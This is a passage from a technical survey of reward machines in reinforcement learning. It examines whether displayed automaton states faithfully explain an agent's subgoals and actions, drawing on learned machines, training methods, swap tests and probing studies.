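ARM-FM, in which GPT-4o writes the labelling function as code, mostly avoids image recognition. The code makes no random mistakes, but if it tests the wrong condition, the display will be wrong in the same way every time. Parac and Ardon note that this code depends on the environment's source code. A physical office has no source code that would give the position of the coffee.

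### Machines learned from rewards

Algorithms that learn the machine from experience search for one that fits the traces of past episodes and their rewards or outcomes. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2021) infer what they call subgoal automata by adding states one at a time until the machine fits every trace. The joint inference method of Xu and colleagues likewise looks for the smallest machine that fits, and *DeepSynth* uses program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from examples. When a new trace contradicts the machine, these methods learn a new one.

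This approach has trouble with noisy labels, because a machine that fits every trace must also fit the sensor's errors. Parać and colleagues therefore let the learner ignore some of the evidence, and the 2026 paper extends the method to neural-network policies. The software draws ten possible traces from each episode according to the label probabilities. Each distinct trace carries a penalty that increases with how often it was drawn, and the learner minimizes the size of the machine plus the penalties of the traces it fails to fit. The software considers a new machine when the beliefs at the ends of episodes disagree too much with the actual outcomes, which the method assumes are known with certainty.

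Parac and colleagues tested sensors whose alarms were correct 80%, 90% or 100% of the time. The arithmetic of the coffee example implies that a sensor in that grid would have to be right at about 99.5% of steps for 80% of its alarms to be correct. In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first thing the agent had to find were noisy. Agents with learned machines did as well as agents with handcrafted machines on the coffee task and on the task with coffee and mail. The subgoal-automaton method worked with perfect labels but did much worse with noisy ones. At the 80% level, agents could learn to visit three places in order, but they did worse with four and mostly failed with five.

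In one test on the coffee task with all the relevant sensors noisy, agents with the learned machine did better than agents with the handcrafted one. With the handcrafted machine, small error probabilities accumulated until the belief wrongly indicated that the task was finished, which could end the episode early. The learned machine's structure made these probabilities accumulate more slowly. But the handcrafted machine described the task exactly, so a machine that is better for training can be a worse basis for an explanation.

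A learned machine can also leave out a necessary step while fitting every trace. In an example from Parac and colleagues, the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine. Every trace that reaches the office then includes coffee, so the smallest machine that fits has a transition for the office and none for coffee. A display based on it would show "It is going to the office" from the start, even while the agent is on its way to the coffee. Parac and colleagues observe that noisy labels can accidentally help, because a missed coffee detection produces a trace in which the agent seems to reach the office without coffee. A more systematic remedy is to give the learner examples of traces that the environment cannot produce.

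When the learner may ignore traces, it can also drop an entire route. In another of the paper's examples, the agent completes the task by visiting either A or B. The penalty is 6 for adding a transition for B and 5 for ignoring the one trace that visits B, so the learner keeps an automaton that recognizes only A. If the agent next goes to B and finishes the task, the automaton remains in its start state and the display still shows the agent as going to A. The paper shows that further episodes can make the learner switch back and forth between an automaton for A and one for B, though it describes endless switching as unlikely in practice.

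Even when a learned machine is correct, the learner gives its states numbers, not names. Equivalent machines can number their states differently, so u₁ may mean something different when one machine replaces another. Someone who wants to display the state in words must therefore describe the states again after each change. The same is true of an automaton inferred from an observed policy.

If the propositions have names, some of the words for describing a state can come from its transitions. A state that the automaton enters on "coffee" and leaves on "office" can be described as "It has the coffee and is now going to the office." This is harder if the automaton can enter the state in several ways, because the description must be true of all of them. *DeepSynth* doesn't require named objects, so a person or another model has to work out what each identifier refers to before describing a state.

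The name a person gives an automaton state can include information that isn't in the automaton. For example, if the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine, a person who knows the task might name the start state "It is fetching coffee for the office." The name would be correct, but the detail about coffee would come from the person's knowledge. If the layout changed, the name could become false even though the automaton stayed the same. One way to test a proposed name is to replay recorded episodes and count how often it was true while the automaton was in that state.

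## Whether the state identifies one subgoal

Even a correct automaton state records only what has happened, while a subgoal concerns what comes next. Descriptions of automaton states often conflate the two. Li and colleagues, who describe the state as memory, also write that it changes as soon as the agent achieves "the current subgoal", which suggests that there is always exactly one. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2021) write more carefully in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* that the states indicate which subgoals the agent has achieved and "which remain to be achieved". Several may remain, and the agent may be able to pursue any of them next.

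A reader can find a state's subgoals by listing its transitions to other states and keeping those that lie on some path to successful completion. If only one transition is left, the state identifies the next subgoal. In the coffee task, both non-terminal states do this, with coffee as the subgoal for u₀ and the office for u₁.

### Coffee and mail in either order

The machine for the task with coffee and mail comes from Toro Icarte and colleagues. Leaving out the decorations, it has four non-terminal states:

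| Automaton state | What the agent has | Events that lead toward completion |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ | nothing | coffee, mail |
| u₁ | coffee only | mail |
| u₂ | mail only | coffee |
| u₃ | coffee and mail | office |

Three of the four states identify one subgoal, but the start state, u₀, does not. An agent on its way to the coffee and an agent on its way to the mail are both in u₀, because neither has caused an event yet.

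Which order is better depends on where the agent stands. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that an agent can learn to fetch whichever item is closer, but the distances to the office matter too. Write d(x, y) for the number of steps between two places. Both routes include the trip between the coffee and the mail, so that part cancels, and fetching the coffee first is shorter when

d(agent, coffee) − d(agent, mail) < d(coffee, office) − d(mail, office).

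For example, in an open room with the coffee at column 0, row 0, the mail at column 8, row 0, and the office at column 1, row 1, the right-hand side is 2 − 8 = −6. An agent at (3, 0) is 3 steps from the coffee and 5 from the mail, a difference of −2, so it should fetch the mail first, which takes 15 steps instead of 19. An agent at (0, 1) should fetch the coffee first, which takes 17 steps instead of 19. An observer who expected the agent to go to the nearer item would be wrong about the agent at (3, 0), and the automaton state would not help, since it is u₀ in both cases.

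The problem grows with the number of items. With N items to collect in any order, the machine needs 2ᴺ states to record which ones the agent has, and there are N! possible orders. Four packages give 16 states and 24 orders. Only five of those states identify one subgoal. In four of them, one package is missing, and in the fifth, the agent has every package and must go to the office. The agent reaches these states last in every episode, so a display that always showed one next stop would be showing a guess during the first three of the five intervals between events.

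### Getting the choice from somewhere else

Han, Dastani and Wang raise this objection to automaton models in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks*, using the two starting positions mentioned earlier. Their method does not use an automaton. A high-level policy reads the environment state and the list of completed subtasks and outputs the next subtask, and a low-level policy chooses moves for that subtask. In their demonstration, the high-level policy outputs "c", for coffee, at the first position and "m", for mail, at the second. The list of completed subtasks is empty both times, so the difference comes from the agent's position.

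Their explanation has two other parts. One is a list of completed subtasks, which shows the observer what has happened, much as an automaton state does. The other is a plan for the rest of the task, such as "mail, then office", found by searching the sequences the agent completed during training. This plan is less reliable than the current subtask, because the search returns the rewarded sequence with the fewest subtasks, and the high-level policy may later choose differently. For example, with four packages to collect, six orders remain after the first package, and all have the same number of subtasks.

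The current subtask can also differ from the next event. Han and colleagues observe that in the coffee task, an agent heading for the office often picks up the coffee on the way. They therefore train the high-level policy as if it had chosen whichever subtask the agent completed. Without this correction, the policy may never learn to choose the coffee. They measured learning performance in eight environments but report no test of the explanations on people.

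In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) keep the automaton and label each state with an agenda, the set of remaining subtasks, and a current objective. When the order is open, the current objective is the whole agenda. Their algorithm splits such a state into one copy for each subtask and treats the agent as being in all the copies at once. In their example, an agent must carry two boxes to a station, one at a time. It learns that the task takes 12 steps if it starts with box 1 and 10 if it starts with box 2, so it starts with box 2. This choice comes from the learned step counts, since the agenda contains both boxes whichever one the agent carries first.

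A designer can also write a machine that allows only one order of subgoals, so every state identifies one subgoal. This can make the agent perform worse. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) generated machines from plans for a Minecraft-like world. It proved that the best policy for a machine that allows every plan earns at least as much reward as the best policy for a machine built from a single plan.

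In one test, the agent had to obtain either gold or a gem. The agent with the permissive machine went for the gem and finished in 60 steps. An agent whose machine allowed only getting gold by crossing a rope bridge took 63 steps, and one whose machine required an iron bridge had not learned to complete the task after 10 million training steps. However, agents with permissive machines took longer to learn.

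The gem plan has five events and the rope-bridge plan has four, so counting the remaining events doesn't show which route is shorter. More memory doesn't solve the problem either. The permissive machine's states record the order in which the agent did things, but an agent with only wood may still go for iron or grass.

### Events to avoid

Many automata also have transitions that the agent should not trigger. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) defines a *reach* subgoal as an event that moves the automaton along some successful path, and an *avoid* subgoal as one that takes it off every such path. In u₁ of the coffee task, the agent should reach the office and avoid decorations. A display could include both: "The agent has the coffee. It must now reach the office without stepping on a decoration."

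One automaton state can have several reach subgoals. In Guo and colleagues' method, learned estimates determine which one the agent pursues. If the agent doesn't achieve it within a time limit, the system switches to another, so the agent may change direction while the automaton state stays the same.

The events to avoid can also depend on this choice. *DeepLTL* (2024), a method for training one policy to follow many temporal-logic instructions, selects a whole sequence of subgoals from the current state. The agent must then avoid any event that leads off the selected path, even if the event belongs to another successful path. In the coffee-and-mail task, an agent that selected "coffee first" would have to avoid the mail until it had the coffee, although the automaton allows either order. The researchers found that avoiding every such event could restrict the policy too much, so the method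 has a setting that lets the agent deviate from the selected path.

### Waiting and tasks without an end

A transition from a state to itself usually means that nothing relevant has happened, but sometimes the agent should stay in its current state, as when a serving robot waits for a customer. Toro Icarte and colleagues' hierarchical method can include a sub-policy for staying in each automaton state. An agent in u₀ of the coffee-and-mail task could then choose to get coffee, get mail or stay in u₀. They left these sub-policies out of their experiments because waiting never helps in those tasks. In a task where waiting does help, "coffee or mail comes next" could be wrong about what the agent is trying to do now.

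In a task that never ends, no event brings the agent closer to completion, so a reader has to look for the next reward. The patrol machine still has one subgoal in each state, because B follows A, C follows B, and so on. Its state shows where the agent is in the current round but not how many rounds the agent has finished.

Some automata for never-ending tasks record a choice by the agent through transitions that require no event, which the agent can take as an extra action. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must either reach a red area or eventually stay in a green area forever. In the start state, the agent chooses between two such transitions, one to a state in which the policy should aim for red and the other to a state in which it should stay in green. The automaton state then identifies a single aim,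 even though nothing in the environment has changed.

*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019) calls such a transition the agent's "guess", and its algorithm disregards the run if the guess is wrong. The state that follows a guess can therefore identify an aim the agent cannot achieve. A designer could add two similar transitions to the coffee-and-mail machine, one for "coffee first" and one for "mail first". The display could then show which one the agent had taken, but not whether its later moves followed from that choice.

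### Different histories in one state

In the coffee-and-mail machine, completing the errands in either order leads to u₃, because the order doesn't affect later rewards. The order can still affect where the agent goes next, because it affects where the agent is standing.

Suppose four packages lie in the corners of a square room, in the order A, B, C, D around the walls, with the office in the middle. An agent that has just reached the state "has A and B" is standing at B if it collected A first, and its shortest route continues to C. If it collected B first, it is standing at A, and its shortest route continues to D.

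Merging states can also remove information about the past. If the office accepted either coffee or tea, the smallest automaton would move to the same state whichever drink the agent picked up. That state would identify the office as the next subgoal, but not which drink the agent was carrying. Learning methods that look for the smallest automaton favor such merging.

### Calls and stacks

An automaton state can identify the next step without showing what the step is for. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by letting one machine call another. In one of its tasks, the agent must make a book from paper and leather. The book machine calls a paper machine and a leather machine, in either order, and then requires one last step. Paper and leather take two steps each. While one of these machines runs, a *call stack* records which machine called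 it and where to continue afterward. A display could use the stack to show that the agent is partway through making leather for the book. If the book is part of a larger task, the stack has another level.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every hierarchy has an equivalent single machine, which accepts and rejects the same sequences of labels, so the hierarchy makes no finer distinctions about the task than that machine does. The hierarchy helps a reader by grouping steps under names such as "leather", whereas the single machine may need exponentially more states.

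A called machine must also finish before its caller can continue. Once the agent has completed the first leather step, the second is the only event that leads toward completion. But a call enters the stack only when the agent triggers the first event of the called machine. Until then the stack is empty and can't be used to tell whether the agent is going for paper or leather. The start state of the coffee-and-mail machine has the same ambiguity.

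The learning algorithm keeps a second stack for the subtasks the agent has chosen. If the agent chooses paper but comes across the first leather ingredient, the leather machine starts and the algorithm updates the second stack to match. A display based on the agent's choices would show "paper" and then "leather", while one based on the call stack would show nothing until the leather machine started.

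In *pushdown* reward machines, the stack can hold arbitrary symbols and has no fixed length limit. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that must find a treasure in a maze and return by the same path. The machine adds each outward move to the stack. On the way back, the agent must reverse the move on top of the stack, and the machine then removes that move. If the agent went right, right and up, it must return by going down, left and left. The automaton state is the same throughout the return, but the top of the stack determines the correct next move at every step. While the agent is searching for the treasure, neither the state nor the stack determines where it should go.

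Showing only the top of the stack can also be misleading. In another of their examples, the stack holds a list of rooms to clean, each of which needs different supplies from a storage room. An efficient agent collects all the supplies before it starts cleaning. If the kitchen is on top, a display that uses only the top symbol would show "It is going to clean the kitchen" even while the agent is fetching supplies for the bathroom. To explain the trip, the display would have to use the rest of the list.

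### What the display can say about the next step

In one version of the office task, the agent earns 1 for delivering coffee alone and 2 for delivering coffee and mail together. Once the agent has the coffee, the automaton state supports the explanation "Coffee is done; mail or office may follow." With a discount factor of 0.9, fetching the mail is worthwhile if it delays the delivery by no more than six steps, since 2 × 0.9⁶ is about 1.06 and 2 × 0.9⁷ is about 0.96. The automaton state contains no distances, so it cannot show whether the detour is worthwhile or whether the agent is making it.

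Developers need information about this agent in its current position to support the sentence "It is going for the mail." If a high-level policy selects subtasks and passes them to a low-level policy, as in Han and colleagues' method, the display can show the selected subtask. Otherwise, developers can run the trained policy many times from the current environment and automaton states and count how often each event comes first. If the agent fetches the mail first in 97 of 100 runs, the display can say "It will probably fetch the mail next." Developers could instead calculate the shortest route, but this gives the right destination only if the agent has learned to take that route.

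## Whether the policy depends on the state

Even when the automaton state identifies one subgoal, the policy may choose its actions without using that state. How likely this is depends on how the developers trained the agent.

### Four ways to train with a reward machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues describe four training methods. All of them learn estimates of the return. Write q(s, u, a) for the estimated return if the agent takes action a in the pair ⟨s, u⟩ and acts as well as it can afterward. The simplest method treats the pair as an ordinary state. After each step it moves the estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

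q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. If the step ends the task, the update omits the γ term. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves for exploration. A table can hold the estimates for a small environment, while in a larger one a neural network computes them from s and u. According to Li and colleagues, deep reinforcement learning commonly uses software to work out u from the labels and pass it to the policy along with s.

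*Counterfactual experiences for reward machines* (CRM) gets more out of each step. Since the machine is known, software can calculate what the same move would have earned in every other automaton state. For each automaton state ū, it looks up the reward r̄ and the next state ū′ = δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)), and then applies the same update:

q(s, ū, a) ← q(s, ū, a) + α [r̄ + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, ū′, a′) − q(s, ū, a)]

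The agent can start learning how to deliver coffee before it has ever carried any. Suppose all estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and an agent without coffee steps down from (4, 5) onto the office cell. The actual reward is 0, so q((4, 5), u₀, down) stays at 0. In u₁ the same move would have earned 1 and ended the task, so q((4, 5), u₁, down) rises to 0.5. If the agent later steps down from (4, 6) to (4, 5), still without coffee, q((4, 6), u₁, down) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.23.

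CRM's updates are valid because the automaton state does not affect the environment's transitions. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives this reason and notes that the updates are not valid in general when the automaton state does affect those transitions. With a table of estimates, CRM converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every pair of environment state and automaton state.

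*Q-learning for reward machines* (QRM) makes the same updates but keeps a separate function q_u(s, a) for each automaton state. With tables, the two methods learn identical values. With neural networks, CRM trains one network that takes u as an input, while QRM trains one network per automaton state and switches between them at each event. In a test environment with moving colored balls, QRM used networks with six layers of 64 units. CRM needed a network with three layers of 1,024 units to do as well.

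*Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines* (HRM) learns policies at two levels. For each transition in the automaton, from u to some next state uₜ, it learns an *option*, a sub-policy that runs until the automaton state changes or the episode ends. The option chooses actions from s alone. During training it receives the automaton's ordinary reward, plus a bonus if the automaton moves to uₜ and, optionally, a penalty if it moves to some other state. A high-level policy π(uₜ | s, u) picks which option to run. In the start state of the coffee-and-mail task, it can choose the coffee option or the mail option, depending on the agent's location.

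| Method | How the automaton state affects the next move | Target stored in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| One policy over the pairs | as an input | none |
| CRM | as an input, with training on every automaton state at every step | none |
| QRM | by selecting a network | none |
| HRM | by limiting which options the high-level policy can choose | the chosen option's next state, uₜ |

Only an HRM agent commits to a named target. When it has chosen the mail option, a display can read "It is going for the mail", because the sub-policy controlling the agent was rewarded in training for reaching the mail. The agent may still not reach the mail next. If it steps on a coffee cell on the way, the automaton state changes, the option ends, and the high-level policy chooses again.

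Araki, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Logical Options Framework*, tie the target to the subgoal instead of the transition. They learn one coffee option for all automaton states, which ends only when the agent reaches the coffee, even if the agent passes the mail first. A "meta-policy" chooses among the options based on the automaton state and the environment state. After that choice, the automaton state has no further effect on the individual moves. "It is going for the coffee" is therefore a faithful explanation, while "It is turning left because it does not have the mail yet" is true only in that the missing mail may have influenced the choice of option.

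HRM is the easiest method to explain, but it does not always perform best. In most of Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, it learned faster than CRM at first but converged to worse policies, because each option is trained to reach its own event quickly, regardless of what the agent must do afterward.

QRM always uses the automaton state u to select a network, but two of its networks can still produce the same actions. With a single policy over pairs of environment state and automaton state, or with CRM, the network takes u as an input, and training determines how much its output depends on u.

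### When the scene already shows progress

The automaton state u adds little to a network's input if the rest of the input contains the same information. Camacho, Varley and colleagues tested this in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2021) by training agents with and without u. A simulated robot arm had to stack one red block on another. The network received an overhead camera image of the table and estimated the value of picking or placing at every pixel. The image always showed how far the task had progressed, because once the arm had picked up a block, only one was left on the table.

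Both agents in the following comparison received extra rewards for progress, and only one received the automaton state. The numbers are the highest estimates for each kind of action during an episode:

| Situation | Action | Correct value | Estimate with the state | Estimate without the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two blocks on the table | pick | 0 | −0.021 | −0.073 |
| two blocks on the table | place | −0.147 | −0.152 | −0.090 |
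| one block in the gripper | pick | −0.210 | −0.355 | −0.150 |
| one block in the gripper | place | 0 | −0.061 | −0.112 |

The estimates for the right and the wrong action were 0.02 to 0.04 apart without the state and 0.13 to 0.29 apart with it. Without the state, the agent sometimes picked when it should have placed. The information was in the image but was hard for the network to extract, so the agent very probably relied on the state when it received it.

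The result changed when Camacho and colleagues made progress easier to see. When one block was bigger than the other, the agent without the automaton state learned the task. In another version, the simulator changed the blocks' color whenever the gripper was holding one, and the agent without the state did as well as the agent with it. An agent that receives both the color and the state could succeed from the color alone, and a display that attributes its moves to the automaton state could then be wrong about every move.

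Robots that follow written instructions have a similar problem, and researchers have studied it more. These robots' policies take a camera image and a sentence such as "pick up the tomato sauce". *LangForce* (2026) trained one such policy without instructions. Across 24 household tasks, that policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a policy that had instructions, because it could usually infer the task from the scene. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, and the models still tended to go for the original object. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) also changed the instruction but not the scene, and found that the policy ignored the instruction where the layout predicted the task.

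An automaton state is usually given to the network as a short one-hot vector, which is easier to use than a sentence. A network might therefore learn to use the state where it would have ignored a sentence. But the instruction experiments show that a policy given the task as an input can reach a good success rate without depending on that input.

### Where an optimal policy must tell the states apart

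Let A\*(s, u) be the set of best actions in the pair ⟨s, u⟩. An optimal policy chooses only actions in this set. If A\*(s, u) and A\*(s, u′) have no action in common, the policy must behave differently in the two pairs, so it cannot ignore the automaton state. In the office, the best move from (4, 6) is left in u₀ and down in u₁, so an agent that plays optimally from both pairs must distinguish having the coffee from not having it.

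The argument must be made separately for each cell. From (3, 7), directly above the coffee, the only best move in u₀ is down. In u₁, down and right are both best moves, since each leads to the office in four steps. Down is a best move in both states, so an optimal policy can ignore the automaton state at this cell. The same policy may therefore depend on the state at (4, 6) but not at (3, 7), although the display gives the same kind of explanation at both cells.

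The argument also requires the agent to be optimal in both pairs. An agent whose episodes all start on (3, 7) and follow the fixed route over the coffee never visits (4, 6) without coffee, so it can earn the highest possible return without having learned what to do in that case. An agent that does tell the states apart may do so without the input u, by using a memory of picking up the coffee or an observation of the cup in its gripper. The explanation "It is going to the office because it has the coffee" would still be right, but the policy would not have used the displayed variable.

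Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, reverse this reasoning to reconstruct a hidden reward machine from behavior. They assume an agent that chooses its actions from s and u and is optimal for an objective that also rewards some randomness. If its action probabilities on the same cell differ after two sequences of labels, the sequences must have led to different automaton states. Their algorithm collects such pairs and searches for the smallest machine that sends the two sequences in each pair to different states. For the patrol task on a 4-by-4 grid, it found six machines that were identical except for how their states were numbered, so every state of the patrol machine affects optimal behavior.

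Other machines have states that cannot be identified from behavior. In one of Shehab and colleagues' examples, a robot has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 forever. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it receives 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, the reward no longer depends on what the robot does, so the optimal policy is to move at random. A display could correctly show "It has succeeded" for one robot and "It has failed" for another while they behaved identically. The algorithm found more than 1,000 machines that fit the behavior when it was allowed up to four states, and it merged success and failure into one state when it was allowed only three.

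### Swapping the state

Developers can test a particular policy by swapping u for another automaton state u′ in the same environment state s and comparing the action probabilities. One measure of the difference is half the sum of the absolute changes:

D(s; u, u′) = ½ Σₐ |π(a | s, u) − π(a | s, u′)|

D is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if no action has positive probability in both states. Suppose that on (4, 6) a policy moves left with probability 0.90 and down with probability 0.04 in u₀, and left with probability 0.05 and down with probability 0.89 in u₁. The other two moves each have probability 0.03 in both states. Then D = ½ (0.85 + 0.85) = 0.85. For a policy whose only input is the agent's position, D is 0 everywhere.

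A low D is most informative on cells where the best actions differ, since on other cells even an ideal policy may not react. A high D shows that the policy depends on u, but the change could be in the wrong direction. If switching from u₀ to u₁ made the agent turn toward the mail room, D would be high and "It is now going to the office" would be false. Developers should therefore check whether the swap makes the action that suits the new state more likely, and let some episodes continue to see where the agent ends up. Li, Serlin and colleagues also set the automaton state by hand in the hot-dog experiment, but they did not compare the robot's moves in this way.

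With HRM, developers would change the chosen target while keeping s and u fixed. For example, they would replace the coffee option with the mail option and check that the agent changes course.

The swap can also produce a combination of inputs that never occurs in normal operation. For example, the network may never have encountered a camera image of a full cup in the gripper together with the automaton state "no coffee yet". Its response would then be weak evidence of how it works with ordinary inputs.

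CRM agents are better suited to the test because CRM trains on such swapped pairs. After each move, CRM updates the network for that move in every automaton state, including states that don't match the scene. For example, when a robot reaches the office with an empty gripper, CRM adds an experience with automaton state u₁, an image of the empty gripper, and a reward of 1. To predict this reward, the network has to rely on u and ignore the gripper. Under the simplest method, the gripper and the automaton state always agree (apart from labelling errors), so the network can learn to use either one.

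CRM should also help an agent whose episodes all start on (3, 7). Each step it takes on the route from the coffee to the office also updates the estimates for u₀. If the agent sometimes explores by moving left from (4, 6), it can learn to go back for the coffee from there, even if it has never stood on that cell without coffee. This argument is based on the update rule, and a large network can still fit the swapped experiences poorly. A swap test on the trained agent would show whether that has happened.

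### Agents that have to work out the state themselves

Some policies receive only observations, so they have no input u to swap and must remember what matters. An observer may still want to describe such an agent by its automaton state, which separate software tracks. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) examined whether training for reward alone makes a network keep track of the state.

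In Allchin's environment, each episode is a sequence of symbols that drive a hidden automaton. At each step the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees the symbols, the number of steps left and whether it controls the current step, but never the automaton state. It receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. In the parity task, for example, the agent succeeds if the sequence contains an even number of 1s.

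Because the automaton is known to the experimenter, the best possible success rate can be calculated exactly. Let V(u, k) be the probability of success under the best play from automaton state u with k steps left. V(u, 0) is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the rest, and for longer sequences

V(u, k) is the average of the maximum and the mean of V(δᵤ(u, a), k − 1) over all symbols a.

In parity, the agent controls the last step half the time. When it does, it can always make the count even, and when it doesn't, it has a 50% chance. The best success rate is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The *normalized reward* is the success rate divided by this maximum, so optimal play scores 1 and random play, which succeeds half the time, scores 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67.

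To test whether a network tracks the state, Allchin trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the true automaton state from the network's internal activations. A probe scores 0 if it does no better than always guessing the most common state, and 1 if it is always right. Allchin counted the state as recovered if the score averaged at least 0.5 over five training runs. The same type of network learned to report the state almost perfectly when trained on the correct answers, so a low probe score after reinforcement learning reflects what the agent learned rather than a limit of the network.

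The main test used 153 new automata with three to seven states. On 106 of them, the trained agents did not encode the state well enough to reach the threshold:

| Type of automaton | Number | State not recovered | State recovered, reward below 0.85 | State recovered, reward 0.85 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

In a permutation automaton, such as the one for parity, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so the agent has to keep a running count of everything that has happened. Allchin suggests that such tasks are hard to learn because a single later random symbol makes an odd and an even final count equally likely, so the reward contains no information about the agent's earlier choice.

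The coffee machine is not a permutation automaton, since stepping on a coffee cell leads to u₁ from both u₀ and u₁. Machines that record completed steps usually merge states this way. Allchin also derived seven automata from real records of processes such as hospital billing and loan applications. None was a permutation automaton, and agents could learn all of them. The 106 failures in 153 therefore don't show how often an agent would lose track of the state of an ordinary reward machine. Allchin chose the mix of automata deliberately, and the hardest group makes up only about 1% of random automata that pass the same screening.

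Agents rarely did well on the automata whose state the probe failed to recover. Of these 106 automata, only 2 had a normalized reward of 0.85 or more, and the median was 0.48. Agents reached 0.85 on 28 automata in total, and the probe recovered the state on the other 26. An agent that performs well on a task of this kind has usually learned the automaton's state. This is encouraging for state explanations, but the two exceptions show that high reward doesn't guarantee that a given agent has learned the state.

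A network can also encode the state and still act poorly. On a task in which the sequence had to end with 1000, the probe was 62 percentage points more accurate than guessing the most common state, but the normalized reward was only 0.41. Similarly, when Allchin adapted the test to a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, the reward in one training run fell to 6% of the optimum while a probe still identified the automaton state with 78% accuracy. Displaying the state would have correctly shown what the model encoded, but it would have explained almost nothing about why the model was failing.

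To test whether the networks used the state they encoded, Allchin shifted their activations toward the pattern for a different automaton state and checked whether the agent switched to the action that suited that state. As a control, Allchin shifted the activations by the same amount in a random direction.

| Policies | Switched after a state edit | Switched after a random edit |
|---|---|---|
| seven policies with extra training to predict the true state | 32–68% | 0–21% |
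| five policies trained on reward alone, for sequences ending in 101 | 4–47% | 4–7% |

In the policies with extra training, the encoded state clearly influenced the actions. Of the five policies trained on reward alone, three reacted more to the state edits than to random edits, and two did not. These five differed only in their random seed, so a developer who finds that one copy of an agent uses the state cannot assume that a retrained copy does too. An edit that doesn't change the actions is weaker evidence than one that does, because the network may store the state in a form that the edit doesn't reach.

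The results held up under several checks. With a more flexible probe, 103 of the 106 failures remained, and varying the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 gave between 86 and 116 failures. The results depend more on the training. With a weaker learning algorithm, five times as much training raised the normalized reward on one counting task from 0.51 to 0.95, and the probe's results improved too. The extra training made no difference on parity.

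Allchin's agents never received the automaton state, whereas reward-machine agents usually do, and this is the most important limit on applying the results to state explanations. An agent with u as an input always has the information, so the probe results apply mainly to displays that track the state separately from the policy. The editing results are relevant to both kinds of agent because they show that a network can contain the state without acting on it.

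### A learned substitute for the automaton state

In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026), the agent learns a replacement for u from experience. One network, the predictor, reads the history of the episode and estimates the probability that the agent will still complete the task. A second network, the actor, chooses the moves using the environment state and the predictor's features, which are the numbers in its second-to-last layer. Neither network receives the automaton, and training requires only a record of which episodes satisfied the task.

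Brozovich and colleagues assume that an agent's chance of success on a given cell depends on how far along it is. Specifically, for every cell s, the success probabilities in any two automaton states differ by more than 4ε, and the predictor's estimates are off by at most ε. Estimates for two histories that end in the same cell and automaton state ⟨s, u⟩ are then within 2ε of each other, while estimates for histories that end on the same cell in different automaton states are more than 2ε apart. The prediction therefore identifies the automaton state on each cell, so some policy that uses s and the features can do as well as the best policy that uses the full history.

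The assumption is strong. In the coffee-and-mail task, an agent with only the coffee and an agent with only the mail can have the same chance of finishing from the same cell, even though they need to go to different places. A very good agent with plenty of time almost always succeeds, so its chances of finishing are close to 1 in all non-terminal states and hard to tell apart. The features can contain more than the single probability computed from them, so the method may still work in these cases, but the proof doesn't cover them.

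A linear classifier recovered the automaton's state from the features with 99.6% and 99.5% accuracy in two tasks where a simulated four-legged robot visited landmarks. In the harder task, the robot earned more reward on average (0.091) than robots trained with two methods that use the automaton explicitly (0.072 and 0.057).

In a third task, the agent had to complete one errand any number of times and then another errand the same number of times. No finite automaton can express this without a limit on the count, and an automaton with a limit of 15 needed 137 states. Four of five training runs reached nine repetitions of each errand, while the fifth stopped at one. The classifier's accuracy averaged 94% and varied widely between runs.

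As support for an explanation, these accuracies have the same weakness as Allchin's probe scores. They show that the automaton state can be read from the predictor, but not that the actor uses it. The features reach the actor as a separate input, so a swap test would be easy. Developers could take two histories that end in the same environment state, one with the first landmark visited and one without, exchange their features, and see whether the robot heads for a different landmark. Brozovich and colleagues report no such test. Displaying the state in words would also require a classifier trained on the true automaton states, so somebody would have to build the automaton that the method was designed to avoid.

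## What the agent may do between events

Even if the displayed state is correct, identifies one subgoal, and influences the policy, an observer still has to infer the agent's individual moves from "the office is next". Creus Castanver and colleagues write that each automaton state "can be thought of as representing a subtask". A subtask such as reaching the office determines how an interval between events ends, but not what the agent does during it.

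The intervals between events take up most of an episode. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot shaped like a cheetah ran back and forth between two points. Agents trained with CRM completed about nine laps in 1,000 steps, which makes about 18 events, about 55 steps apart. At every step, the policy set the force on six joints.

### Equal labels give equal explanations

Write σ(t) for the labels at step t of an episode, u(t) for the automaton state after that step, and r(t) for the reward. The automaton starts in u(0) = u₀, and in a simple reward machine

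u(t) = δᵤ(u(t − 1), σ(t)) and r(t) = δᵣ(u(t − 1), σ(t)).

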